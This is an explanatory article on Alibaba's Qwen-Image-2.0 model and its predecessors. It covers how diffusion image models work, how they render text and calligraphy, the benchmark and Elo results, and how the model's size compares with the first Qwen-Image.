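# Qwen-Image-2.0: Alibaba's unified image generation and editing model

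## How image generation and editing models work

Qwen-Image-2.0 is an image model that Alibaba's Qwen team released on 10 February 2026. In text-to-image generation, it makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. In instruction-based editing, it changes one or more existing pictures by following a written instruction. It uses the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, for both tasks. The model is best known for rendering long passages of text inside pictures, including Chinese calligraphy.

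Qwen-Image-2.0 is a diffusion model, a type of model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the development of these models from Stable Diffusion, which brought good image synthesis to a wide public in 2022, to current systems. Current systems mostly use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and train them with a method called flow matching. They also increasingly combine generation with editing. Qwen-Image-2.0 has the usual three parts of such systems: an autoencoder, a diffusion transformer and a condition encoder.

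### Compressing the picture

A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel colour picture contains about 3.1 million numbers, three for every pixel. A transformer that worked on all of them would be far too slow, so an autoencoder (VAE) compresses the picture first. One half of this network turns the picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other half rebuilds a picture from it.

A picture of height H and width W becomes a latent grid of H/f by W/f cells, where f is the factor by which each side shrinks. Each cell holds C numbers, where C is the number of channels. With f = 8 and C = 16, a common choice, the example picture becomes 128 × 128 cells holding about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth as many as in the original.

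The cells, or small groups of them, are the tokens that the transformer processes. Since a transformer relates every token to every other, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*. Going from f = 8 to f = 16 cuts the number of cells to a quarter and that computation to a sixteenth. This gives designers a strong reason to compress heavily, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses f = 16. However, heavier compression loses fine detail, which matters most for text.

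### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts from real pictures. The training program takes the latent of one picture, x_0, draws a grid of random noise of the same size, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·noise

Here t runs from 0, the clean latent, to 1, pure noise. As t grows, every number in the grid moves in a straight line from its clean value to its noise value. The speed and direction of that movement, the velocity, stay the same all the way:

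velocity = noise − x_0

If a number in the grid has a clean value of 0.8 and the noise drawn for it is −0.4, the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

The diffusion transformer receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded prompt, and predicts the velocity for every number in the grid. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give this objective as the basis of their work on the model.

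Generating a new picture reverses this process, starting from pure noise at t = 1. At each step, the transformer predicts a velocity, and the sampling program moves every number a small distance in the opposite direction. With perfect predictions and four steps, the number in the example would go from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8. The autoencoder then decodes the finished latent into pixels.

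Although the path is straight, the model covers it in small steps because pure noise fits every possible picture equally well. Suppose the clean value is 0.8 in half of the training pictures and −0.8 in the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error then points to the middle, so one big step lands on 0, a value that occurs in no picture. On a whole image, the result would be a blur. After a small step, the mixture is slightly closer to one of the candidates, so the next prediction can point more towards that candidate, and so on.

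A denoising step is one pass through the transformer that removes part of the noise. The standard version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). The early steps matter more than the late ones. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an openly documented image model, Chen, Chen and colleagues explain that the picture has no structure yet at high noise, so an error made then carries through all later steps. Near the end, most of the content has settled. They therefore spent a larger share of the later training on very noisy mixtures.

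### Steering the result with a prompt

The condition encoder connects the picture to the user's words. It is a language model whose internal representation of the prompt goes into the diffusion transformer along with the noisy latent. The Qwen models use a vision-language model, which takes both text and pictures as input. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for this choice in the first Qwen-Image model: a vision-language model has already learned to relate words to visual content, it handles language about as well as a text-only model, and it can take in a source picture for editing. The encoder's weights stay fixed while the diffusion transformer trains.

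A prompt supplied in this way often has too weak an effect. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the program now and then withholds the prompt (10% of the time for Qwen-Image-2.0), so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. During generation the sampler computes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them. *Pronunciation Editing for Finnish Speech using Phonetic Posteriorgrams* (2025), which applies the same technique to sound, has the formula in terms of velocities:

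guided velocity = v_with + w(v_with − v_without)

If the prediction for one number is −1.2 with the prompt and −0.7 without it, a guidance strength of w = 2 gives −1.2 + 2 × (−0.5) = −2.2. With w = 0, the formula gives the ordinary prediction, −1.2. A higher w makes pictures match the prompt more closely, but it also makes pictures from the same prompt more alike. Guidance also slows generation, because every step needs two predictions.

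### What editing adds

An editing model receives a picture as well as an instruction, and it has to meet two conflicting demands. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* illustrates them with a portrait. Changing the hair colour should leave every detail of the face unchanged. Changing the pose requires changing large parts of the picture, but the person must still be recognisably the same and the scene must still make sense.

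The first Qwen-Image model meets these demands by encoding the source picture twice. The vision-language model extracts what the picture shows, such as a woman, a red bag and a street, while the autoencoder supplies a latent with the exact colours and textures. Both go to the diffusion transformer. LLaDA-Image, by Chen and colleagues, uses a similar arrangement, but the source picture bypasses the language model and reaches the transformer both through a separate image encoder and as a latent. According to Chen and colleagues, a description of the content is not enough to preserve the appearance of areas that should not change.

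When the model edits an image, the output still begins as noise. The transformer redraws the whole picture using the source image as a guide, including the parts the user didn't ask to change. It doesn't copy any pixels from the source, so a face elsewhere in the picture may change slightly, and the model has to learn from examples how to keep it the same.

Editing systems normally receive the source image at every denoising step. Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, tested whether this is always best. They took three models that can both generate and edit, and switched them to plain text-to-image mode for part of the process. Edits improved across four benchmarks, while average similarity to the source stayed close to that of ordinary editing. The timing of the switch determined the balance between improving the edit and preserving the source.

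### Why the two jobs often had separate models

Generation and editing use the same machinery, but many developers of open models have released a separate version for each, mainly because editing data is scarce. Captioned pictures are abundant, but an editing example needs a source picture, an instruction, and a target picture that differs from the source only in what the instruction asks. Such triplets rarely exist ready-made. *UniLiP* (2025) reports 36 million samples for generation and 1.5 million for editing.

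Many developers fill the gap with artificial examples, which cause problems of their own. In *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, Ma, Tan and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Meituan describe trying to build one model for both tasks. The synthetic pictures in the editing data made the generated images noticeably less photographic than those of a model trained only on real pictures, so the team split the model in two. They attribute the problem to the data and explicitly rule out the architecture as the cause. *VIBE* (2026) reports that training on editing triplets alone substantially weakened a model's ability to generate pictures from text, because the model overfitted to quirks of the small editing set.

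Mixing the two kinds of data seems to solve much of this. The UniLiP developers tested the approach on a small model, and joint training beat training on edits alone on every editing measure. Chen and colleagues drew half of the examples in their editing stage from ordinary text-to-image data to keep the model from losing its earlier abilities. Editing data may also help image generation. In *Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026), a study of a faster Qwen model, adding editing examples improved text-to-image results. These are all developers' tests on their own models, but they agree with Meituan's diagnosis. One model can do both jobs if its developers can find enough good editing data.

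### Why written text is hard

Small errors are easier to notice in an image's text than in natural objects, because a misplaced stroke in a letter looks like a spelling mistake, while a leaf at a slightly wrong angle still looks like a leaf.

Some of the damage happens before the diffusion transformer runs, when the autoencoder compresses the picture in blocks. With f = 16, a Chinese character 16 pixels high and wide falls into about one cell of the latent, and the few numbers in that cell must record all its strokes. If they cannot, the strokes blur and merge on decoding. Common measures of picture quality barely change when this happens. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, "orange" turns into "orango", and a standard pixel-by-pixel score hardly changes although one letter in six is wrong.

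They therefore measured the loss with text-recognition software. They ran about 3,000 crops from real documents through various autoencoders, with no image generation involved, and compared the recognised text before and after. A score of 1 means identical text. One autoencoder from the Cosmos family, with f = 8 and 16 channels, scored 0.90. Another from that family, with f = 16 and the same 16 channels, destroyed most of the text and scored 0.15. No diffusion model can write small print through an autoencoder like that. More channels preserve much of the detail (another autoencoder with f = 16 but 64 channels reached 0.88), but they may make the latent harder for the diffusion transformer to model.

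Another weakness is that the condition encoder's output may carry a word's meaning more clearly than its spelling, because language models usually read text in chunks of several letters. Ma and colleagues addressed this by splitting quoted text in the prompt into single characters. *FreeText* (2026) describes a related failure in which a model draws what a word stands for instead of writing the word.

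These problems are worse in Chinese. English uses 26 letters in two cases, while Ma and colleagues count about 3,000 common Chinese characters and more than 5,000 rare ones that rarely appear in ordinary pictures. Many characters have dense strokes, and some look nearly identical, such as 土 (earth) and 士 (scholar), which differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer.

Models can do much worse on rare characters than on common ones. Ma and colleagues asked models to write 8,105 characters, one per picture, and Seedream 4.0, a commercial model from ByteDance, got 94.8% right in the most common of three groups, 41.2% in the middle one and 2.3% in the rarest. Their own model was trained on more than 10 million artificially rendered text samples, with extra training on the characters it got wrong, and it got 70.3% right in the rarest group. So the shortage of examples looks like a large part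 of the problem, and one that developers can fix. Writing several characters in a row is harder, and Ma and colleagues report that their model became noticeably less stable when it had to do so.

The longer the text in an image, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a model gets each character right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, only about 5% of its attempts at a 300-character passage will be flawless. Even one error can matter on a poster or a menu. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of dense text in English and Chinese, gives the examples of a missing price and a wrong opening time, and warns that small print can be wrong or unreadable even when the title is correct.

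### Elo ratings

For overall quality no reading software will do, and developers often rely on votes. On public comparison sites such as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, receives pictures from two unnamed models and picks the better one. From many such votes the site computes an Elo rating for each model, a system borrowed from chess. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the expected share of votes for A is

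P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives P = 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, so voters would prefer the higher-rated model in about 64 of 100 contests. Equal ratings give P = 0.5.

Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only when both come from the same pool of models and voters, so a rating of 1,200 for generation cannot be compared with a rating of 1,200 for editing. The rating also combines every kind of request into one number, so a model that wins on portraits and loses on posters can get the same rating as a model that does the reverse. A wrong character in small print does not affect the vote if the voter does not read it.

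## August to December 2025: the first Qwen-Image models

On 4 August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team, known until then for its language models, released the weights and a technical report for its first image model, Qwen-Image (Qwen, 2025). Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they credit it and include the licence text. The August release could only generate images from text. In a launch-day blog post, *Qwen-Image*, Willison (2025) quotes the team's plan to release an editing version later.

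### The parts of the model

Qwen-Image's diffusion transformer has 20 billion parameters. Its condition encoder, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, has 7 billion, and its autoencoder has 127 million. The autoencoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8. The transformer groups the resulting latent cells into 2 × 2 blocks, so each image token covers 16 × 16 pixels. At the highest training resolution, 1,328 × 1,328 pixels, an image becomes 83 × 83 = 6,889 tokens.

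The team took the autoencoder from Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video model, because it wanted a base for later video work. It retrained only the decoder, using PDFs, slides, posters and synthetic paragraphs, to render small text more clearly. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a different autoencoder.

The condition encoder receives the prompt preceded by a fixed instruction to describe the picture's colours, quantities, text, shapes, textures and spatial relationships. The transformer receives the output of the encoder's last layer, one vector per token. Its 60 layers process text and image tokens in two streams with separate weights. In every layer, each token can attend to all tokens in both streams.

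### MSRoPE: one grid for text and picture

A transformer has no built-in sense of order, so every token needs a position. Qwen-Image uses a variant of rotary position embedding (RoPE), a method common in language models. Before the network compares two tokens, RoPE rotates the vector of each by an angle proportional to its position. If the tokens are at positions m and n, and θ is the angle per position, the comparison depends only on the difference between the two angles:

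mθ − nθ = (m − n)θ

RoPE encodes how far apart tokens are. An image token has a row and a column, which RoPE handles separately. The words of a prompt have neither, so the designers must decide where in the grid to put them.

Qwen addresses this with Multimodal Scalable RoPE (MSRoPE), which counts rows and columns from the centre of the image. It gives each text token equal row and column numbers, so the prompt lies along an extension of the image's diagonal.

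In a picture of 4 × 4 tokens, the rows and columns are numbered −2, −1, 0 and 1, so the top left token is at (−2, −2) and the bottom right token is at (1, 1). A three-token prompt continues the diagonal at (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The row distance between any two text tokens equals the column distance, so the prompt still works as an ordinary one-dimensional sequence.

If the picture grows to 6 × 6 tokens, its rows and columns run from −3 to 2. The original 16 positions keep their numbers, the new ones form a ring around them, and the prompt now starts at (3, 3). Counting from the top left corner would have renumbered the centre of the picture. Keeping the original numbers is useful for a model that trains on small pictures first and large ones later.

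Seedream 3.0, a ByteDance model from earlier in 2025, also counts from the centre but puts the prompt in a single row. In the 4 × 4 example, its text tokens could be at (0, 2), (0, 3) and (0, 4), which looks like a continuation of the picture's row 0. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* argues that this makes text and image tokens in that row harder to tell apart, and that no other row is an obviously better choice. The argument is plausible, but the report supports it with a diagram rather than an experiment that trains the same model under each scheme, so it is unknown how much MSRoPE contributes to picture quality.

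### How the model learned to write

The retrained decoder is the only part of this design specific to rendering text. The model learned this skill from which images it was trained on and in what order.

The team collected billions of pictures with captions. About 55% show nature, objects and scenes, 27% are designs such as posters, slides and artworks, 13% show people, and 5% are artificial images of text. The team excluded pictures made by other AI models because they often contain distorted text and other faults. Qwen2.5-VL wrote many of the captions, with instructions to copy any visible text, such as the words on a shop sign, in quotation marks.

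The team trained the model on a curriculum that began with pictures of about 256 × 256 pixels, mostly to teach it what things look like, and introduced written text gradually. They added synthetic images containing text only in the fourth of seven data stages, when the model had become reasonably stable. At that stage they also sorted the pictures by the language of their text (English, Chinese, other or none) to keep the groups balanced. The texts grew from short and simple to whole paragraphs, while the resolution rose to 640 and finally 1,328 pixels per side.

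Real pictures alone were not enough, because many Chinese characters hardly ever appear in them. The team also removed real pictures with very dense or very small text, which are hard to caption correctly. It made up for the shortage with three kinds of artificial images:

- Paragraphs from large text collections on a plain background. If the software could not draw one of the characters, for instance because the font lacked it, the team threw out the whole paragraph.
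- Text on paper, wooden boards and similar surfaces, placed into realistic scenes. These taught the model how writing looks in the world.
- Slides and user interfaces built from templates, in which a program replaced the placeholder text and kept the layout. These taught it to follow instructions about position, font and colour.

After this main training, the team fine-tuned the model on a smaller set of clear, detailed and realistic pictures. Annotators then chose the best and worst of several pictures made from the same prompt, and the team trained the model to favour the better ones. A final, smaller round used scores from a reward model, a network that rates pictures. This preference training raised the model's score from 0.87 to 0.91 on GenEval, which tests whether objects have the right number, colour and position.

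### Two readings of the source picture

The technical report also describes an editing version, in which both Qwen2.5-VL and the autoencoder read the source picture.

Qwen2.5-VL receives the source picture and the user's instruction, after a fixed request to describe the picture's main features and explain how the instruction should change them. Its output enters the transformer's text stream. The autoencoder converts the source picture into a latent, which enters the image stream next to the noisy latent of the new picture.

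The transformer now processes two pictures, and patches in the same place in each have the same row and column. MSRoPE therefore adds a third number, the frame, to distinguish them. For example, the patch at row −1, column 0 could be (0, −1, 0) in the new picture and (1, −1, 0) in the source. The shared row and column still link the two patches. A full-size source picture doubles the number of image tokens to 13,778 and roughly quadruples the work of comparing them with one another.

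According to the report, Qwen2.5-VL's reading helps the model follow instructions and the autoencoder's latent helps it preserve details and structure, but the report gives no figures for either effect. To make the two work together, the team trained the model to generate pictures from text, edit pictures, and reproduce them unchanged, all at the same time.

### Text results

For Chinese, the team built its own test, ChineseWord. It covers the 8,105 characters of China's official standard list, which has three tiers: 3,500 common characters, 3,000 less common ones and 1,605 rare ones. For each prompt, the model has to generate a picture of a single character.

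The other tests came from outside researchers. LongText-Bench has 160 prompts with long passages of text from eight kinds of situations. CVTG-2K has 2,000 prompts, each requiring English text in two to five places in the picture. The Qwen team ran all the tests and compared its model with Seedream 3.0 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at its high quality setting.

| Test | Qwen-Image | GPT Image 1 | Seedream 3.0 |
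|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseWord, common characters | 97.3% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| ChineseWord, less common | 40.5% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| ChineseWord, rare | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| ChineseWord, all | 58.3% | 36.1% | 33.1% |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese (0 to 1) | 0.946 | 0.619 | 0.878 |
| LongText-Bench, English (0 to 1) | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| CVTG-2K, correct English words | 82.9% | 85.7% | 59.2% |

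Qwen-Image was clearly ahead at rendering Chinese text and slightly behind GPT Image 1 in English. Its lead in Chinese came mostly from common characters. It rendered about 3,400 of the 3,500 common characters correctly, but only about 100 of the 1,605 rare ones, so the artificial text images had not solved the problem with rare characters as intended. Meituan's LongCat-Image did far better on rare characters later in 2025.

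Qwen's launch post showed much more ambitious examples, including a handwritten poem on a sheet of paper that takes up less than a tenth of the picture. Another example was a bookshop window with four titles. The prompt misspelled one of them as "The slient patient", and Qwen says the model reproduced the mistake, which suggests that it copied the letters of the prompt rather than recalling a familiar title. But Qwen chose these pictures itself, so they don't show how often such prompts fail.

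The post also overstates the results a little. It says the model achieved state-of-the-art results on all six general generation and editing tests it names. But on GSO, which tests whether a model can show a known object from a new angle, a specialised 3D model, CRM, did slightly better on all three measures in the technical report.

### What early users and voters found

A VentureBeat reporter tried the model on launch day through Qwen Chat, the team's public website, and was disappointed. The pictures had several errors in their text and content, even after the reporter reworded the prompts and tried repeatedly. In this brief test, the model was not noticeably better than Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Willison asked for a raccoon holding a sign that read "I love trash", and it came out correctly.

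These few pictures are weak evidence, but VentureBeat's experience fits the benchmark figures better than it may seem. On CVTG-2K, about one English word in six was wrong. If errors were independent, an eight-word sign would come out perfect only about 22% of the time. Errors probably cluster in bad pictures, which would make the real share higher. The wording of the prompt may also matter. In the model's code repository, Qwen (2025) recommends having a language model rewrite prompts first, and the sample code automatically adds phrases such as "Ultra HD, 4K".

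VentureBeat also raised two concerns for businesses. Qwen did not disclose where its training images came from, and unlike Adobe and OpenAI, it offered no legal support to customers sued over images they had made.

To measure overall quality, the team used AI Arena, a voting site that Alibaba runs. More than 200 evaluators compared pictures from six models, using about 5,000 prompts, and each model took part in at least 10,000 comparisons. Qwen-Image came third. It trailed the leader, Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, by 30 Elo points, which means voters would prefer the Google model in about 54% of direct comparisons. It led GPT Image 1 by somewhat more than 30 points. The team left out prompts with Chinese text because most of the competitors could not handle them reliably, so the ranking does not reflect Qwen-Image's greatest strength. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues described it as a strong open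 counterpart to the leading commercial systems.

### The editing models

Qwen-Image-Edit, a separate model built on Qwen-Image and also released under Apache 2.0, followed on 18 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image-Edit*, warned that it was a 54 GB download and seemed to use all 64 GB of his computer's memory. Generating and editing images required two models of this size, but open-source developers soon got Qwen-Image to run with only 4 GB of graphics memory by loading it one layer at a time.

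The technical report had already included results for an editing version. On GEdit-Bench, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores edits from 0 to 10, this version scored 7.56 for English instructions, practically tying with GPT Image 1's 7.53, and 7.52 for Chinese ones, against GPT Image 1's 7.30.

On the model's download page, Qwen describes correcting a calligraphy of the *Orchid Pavilion Preface*, a classic fourth-century Chinese text. Qwen-Image had produced it with several wrong characters. The team drew boxes around two of them and asked Qwen-Image-Edit to correct them. It failed on the rarer one, 稽, writing 日 instead of 旨 in the lower right corner. The team then boxed just that part and asked again. After more rounds, the whole text was correct. So the first models could produce a long piece of calligraphy without errors only if a person who knew the text checked it character by character.

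The next version, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, came out on 22 September. Its main addition was editing with several source pictures, for example to put two people from different photographs into one scene. The model worked best with one to three pictures, and it accepted sketches, depth maps and diagrams of body positions as guides. Qwen also reported that faces and products changed less during edits, and that users could now change the font, colour and material of text.

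Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 appeared on 23 December, although the number in its name suggests November. Qwen says the model reduces image drift (unwanted changes to the picture during an edit) and keeps people more consistent, particularly when it combines separate portraits into a group photo. The team also built in the effects of several popular LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that users had trained for purposes such as changing the lighting or the viewpoint. Other additions were for industrial design and for geometry, where the model could draw construction lines on a figure. The announcement includes sample pictures but no measurements, so it is unclear how much the model improved on the September version.

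Four days earlier, on 19 December, the team had released *Qwen-Image-Layered* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which splits a picture into layers with transparent backgrounds, much like layers in Photoshop, instead of redrawing the whole picture. A user can then move or recolour one layer without touching the others. Qwen shows the same picture split into three layers and into eight, and the model can split any layer again.

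### The second generation model

The generation line got only one update in 2025, Qwen-Image-2512, on 31 December. Alibaba Cloud lists three improvements: more realistic people, finer natural textures such as fur and water, and more accurate text with better layouts. Its post compares pictures from the August and December models for the same prompts. In one comparison, an elderly couple have smooth, artificial-looking faces in the August picture and wrinkles in the December one. The text examples include a slide with a timeline of all the team's image releases and a poster with twelve captioned scenes from a healthy day.

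The only measurement in the announcement is a new round of voting on AI Arena, with more than 10,000 blind comparisons. Qwen-Image-2512 came fourth overall and first among open models, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new open Qwen image model aims for more natural looking results*. The change from third place in August doesn't mean the model got worse, because the competitors had changed too. The votes don't measure how much better the new model was at writing text, and Alibaba Cloud gave no new scores on ChineseWord or LongText-Bench, which do measure it.

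At the end of 2025, generation and editing still needed separate models. Qwen-Image-2.0 combined them six weeks later.

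## February 2026: what Alibaba announced

Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.0 on 10 February 2026, a week before Chinese New Year. Until then, the Qwen team had developed separate models for image generation, where it aimed for accuracy and realism, and for editing, where it aimed for new functions and consistency. Version 2.0 merged the two, according to *Qwen-Image-2.0*, an article by inference.sh, a company that sells access to the model.

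The new model makes pictures of up to 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, about 2.4 times as many pixels as the first Qwen-Image produced at its highest training resolution. Qwen calls this resolution native, meaning that the model generates the picture at full size instead of enlarging a smaller one. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* notes, however, that models often produce repeated textures and inconsistent lighting at this size.

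Prompts can be up to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That limit covers both the text to appear in the picture and the description of everything else. The team also promised a smaller and faster model. inference.sh advertises 2K pictures "in seconds" but doesn't name the hardware.

At launch, the public had to judge the model mostly by sample pictures, because the team published neither weights nor a technical paper. Qwen chose the samples, so they show the model at or near its best, and the launch coverage doesn't give the number of failed attempts behind them. An error in a sample is more informative than a success, since the team could have picked a better picture if it had one.

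### Slides, posters and comics

Qwen described the model's skill with text under five headings: precision (准), complexity (多), aesthetics (美), realism (真) and alignment (齐).

Qwen illustrates the model's precision with a presentation slide showing a timeline of the Qwen-Image models, including dates, project names and technical terms. Qwen had presented the December model with a similar slide, but this one also contains small before-and-after pictures of edits, so the model had to draw several scenes inside a larger one and keep each subject the same across a pair. All the text on the slide is correct, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides*.

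As an example of complexity, the team showed an image of a report on an A/B test, an experiment that compares two versions of a product. The image has three columns with key figures, flowcharts and tables of business results. The prompt supplied all the content, down to the revenue figures, confidence intervals and label positions, so the model had to copy and arrange the numbers but not calculate them.

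For a bilingual travel poster, a language model expanded the user's short request into a detailed prompt, which Qwen-Image-2.0 then turned into a picture. Much of the poster's wording therefore probably came from the language model.

This division of labour matters for anyone who wants to use the results. In *Qwen-Image-2.0 is Here*, Dogra (2026) describes asking for a poster about the favourites to win the Cricket World Cup, two days after the launch. The prompt named four teams but left the system to supply the statistics and star players. The poster looked simple and professional, but its information was wrong, and one player held a tennis racket. Wrong facts are a serious fault on a poster meant to inform people, although Dogra calls these inaccuracies trivial, and good typography makes them more believable. Users can reduce the risk by putting checked facts in the prompt, as Qwen did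 for its A/B report.

The examples of alignment include comics with dialogue centred in the speech bubbles and a calendar for February 2026. The calendar has lunar dates below the ordinary ones and marks the Spring Festival holiday. It is one of the more useful samples because each cell has one correct value that anyone can check.

Qwen demonstrated the model's realism with text on objects. In an office scene, handwritten notes cover a glass whiteboard, with slight smudges and a reflection of the window behind the viewer. A person in the same scene wears a T-shirt that reads "Qwen-Image", and the letters stretch with the fabric. The model has to bend, shade and partly obscure the letters while keeping them readable.

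### What calligraphy demands

The most ambitious text sample is the *Orchid Pavilion Preface*, which the team had also used to demonstrate its first editing model. Qwen-Image-2.0 wrote nearly all of it in small regular script, a neat style with separate strokes. According to The Decoder, the team said a handful of characters were wrong.

The *Preface* has 324 characters. If five were wrong, the model got 98.5% of them right. A model with that accuracy would still write the whole text perfectly in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, if errors were independent. This may be why Qwen showed a version with mistakes. The first Qwen-Image had also produced the *Preface* with several wrong characters. Neither example comes with an exact count of errors, so we can't tell from the two pictures how much the model improved.

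Qwen showed calligraphy in small regular script; running script, in which strokes flow into one another; and the Slender Gold Script of Emperor Huizong, who ruled China from 1100 to 1126. Slender Gold has thin strokes with sharp ends. The model has to shape every stroke to suit the script without turning one character into another. It wrote the *Preface* in regular script, but the most famous version is in running script, so the model probably wasn't just reproducing a well-known picture.

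The characters must also be in the right order. Traditional Chinese text runs from top to bottom in columns, and the columns run from right to left. A person writes one character after another, but a diffusion model develops the whole picture at once, so it has to work out where each character belongs. With n characters in a column, character number k belongs in

column (from the right) = ⌈k/n⌉

row (from the top) = k − n(⌈k/n⌉ − 1)

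where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the *Preface* has 18 characters in each column, it fills 18 columns, and character 40 belongs in the third column from the right, fourth from the top. If the model leaves out one character, it must either leave a gap or move every later character up by one place. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists missing characters among the typical faults of long text in generated pictures, along with distorted characters and collapsing layouts.

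The higher resolution helps by giving each character more pixels. If those 18 columns fill a picture 2,048 pixels wide, each character is about 114 pixels wide and covers roughly 7 × 7 cells of the latent. In a picture 1,328 pixels wide, it would be only about 74 pixels wide. If the text fills only a quarter of the larger picture's area, each character shrinks to about 57 pixels wide, or between three and four latent cells per side, which is not much for a character with 15 or 20 strokes.

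Finally, the text needs a suitable place. Chinese painters often write a poem in calligraphy on the same sheet as a picture, and Qwen imitated this with "Bells Ringing in the Rain", by the Song dynasty writer Liu Yong. The complete poem is written in vertical columns beside a boat on shallow water, willows and a crescent moon. The model put the writing in an empty part of the painting.

Qwen also had the model write poems onto existing photographs. This kind of edit requires the model to find a free area, match the writing to the picture and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

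These qualities are hard to measure. Text-recognition software can check characters in regular script but is less reliable with running script, and it doesn't test whether a piece of Slender Gold looks right. Testing that would require people who know calligraphy, and the launch coverage mentions no such test.

### Realistic scenes and edited photographs

Several samples contain little or no text. The best known is a summer forest in which the Qwen team says the model distinguishes more than 23 shades of green, from waxy leaves to velvety moss. The number came from the prompt, which asked for 23 distinct shades. The picture may well show a wide range of greens, but the coverage includes no count of them.

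Another sample shows a horse on top of a man. Image models tend to reverse such requests and put the man on the horse, because their training pictures almost always show the two that way. Qwen's prompt made this mistake less likely by describing the pose in detail, including where the horse's forelegs pressed on the man's back. The sample is better evidence that the model can follow a long description than that it can understand a short, unusual one.

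The editing samples include a grid of nine poses made from a single portrait, and cartoon characters placed in a photograph of a real city with matching perspective and shadows. Another sample merges two photographs into what Qwen presents as a natural group picture. A caption in The Decoder points out that both photographs show the same person, which makes the example less demanding than it sounds. A model combining two different people can mix up their features, for example by giving one person the other's nose, but nobody would notice this mistake when both pictures show the same person.

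Qwen also argued that any progress in generation would now improve editing, because one set of weights does both. This is plausible, since other developers had found that training on both tasks together improved editing results. But a shared model can also lose some of one skill while it learns the other, and sample pictures can't rule that out.

### Where the 7 billion parameters come from

The Decoder reports that Qwen-Image-2.0 has 7 billion parameters, roughly a third of the first model's 20 billion, and that the Qwen team credits the reduction to months of work merging the two lines of models.

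PixVerse's *Qwen-Image-2.0*, an article by a company that offers AI video tools, gives a more complete parameter count, with 8 billion for the encoder, Qwen3-VL, and 7 billion for the "diffusion decoder". inference.sh gives the same two numbers. The diffusion decoder is the diffusion transformer, not the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the picture. PixVerse cites Qwen's launch post, so the numbers most likely come from Qwen.

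Other descriptions of the model are vaguer about its size. The official feature list, as Dogra summarises it, describes the model as smaller but gives no number. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* introduces the transformer and the encoder but doesn't give the transformer's size. PixVerse refers readers to a technical report for details, but the report it identifies is the August 2025 one on the first Qwen-Image.

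Later in the year, Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, also gave 7 billion parameters for Qwen-Image-2.1, the successor with open weights. This is some indirect support for the February figure, because anyone can count the parameters of an open model, so Alibaba would have little reason to misstate the number. The two models could still differ in size, but 7 billion is credible for both.

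When Qwen introduced the first Qwen-Image model in August 2025 as a "20B MMDiT", it counted only the diffusion transformer. The whole system also needed a condition encoder, which was slightly smaller than the new model's encoder.

| Part | First Qwen-Image | Qwen-Image-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 20 billion | 7 billion |
| Condition encoder | 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Both parts | 27 billion | 15 billion |

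The transformer shrank by 65%, but the two parts together shrank by only about 44%. The first model's autoencoder is too small to noticeably change that model's total.

Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes. At that size, the new model would take up about 30 GB, with 14 GB for the transformer and 16 GB for the encoder. The first model's 27 billion parameters would take up about 54 GB, which matches the 53.97 GB download that Qwen published in August 2025. *Qwen Image Model*, a blog post about running the first model at home, lists 40 GB for its transformer and 16 GB for its encoder.

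The smaller transformer affects speed more than the model's total size does, because the encoder reads the prompt once while the transformer runs at each of the 40 denoising steps. With the same number of image tokens, a transformer a third of the size needs roughly a third of the computation per step. Larger images normally have more tokens, which can offset part of that reduction.

### Third in generation, second in editing

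The launch coverage contains one kind of measurement, the Elo ratings from blind votes on AI Arena. PixVerse gives the ratings as they stood on 9 February, the day before the release:

| Place | Text-to-image generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nano Banana Pro (Google), 1,050 | Nano Banana Pro (Google), 1,042 |
| 2 | GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI), 1,043 | Qwen-Image-2.0, 1,034 |
| 3 | Qwen-Image-2.0, 1,029 | Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance), 1,011 |
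| 4 | Nano Banana (Google), 1,010 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, 1,002 |
| 5 | Imagen 4 Ultra (Google), 1,005 | Nano Banana (Google), 1,000 |

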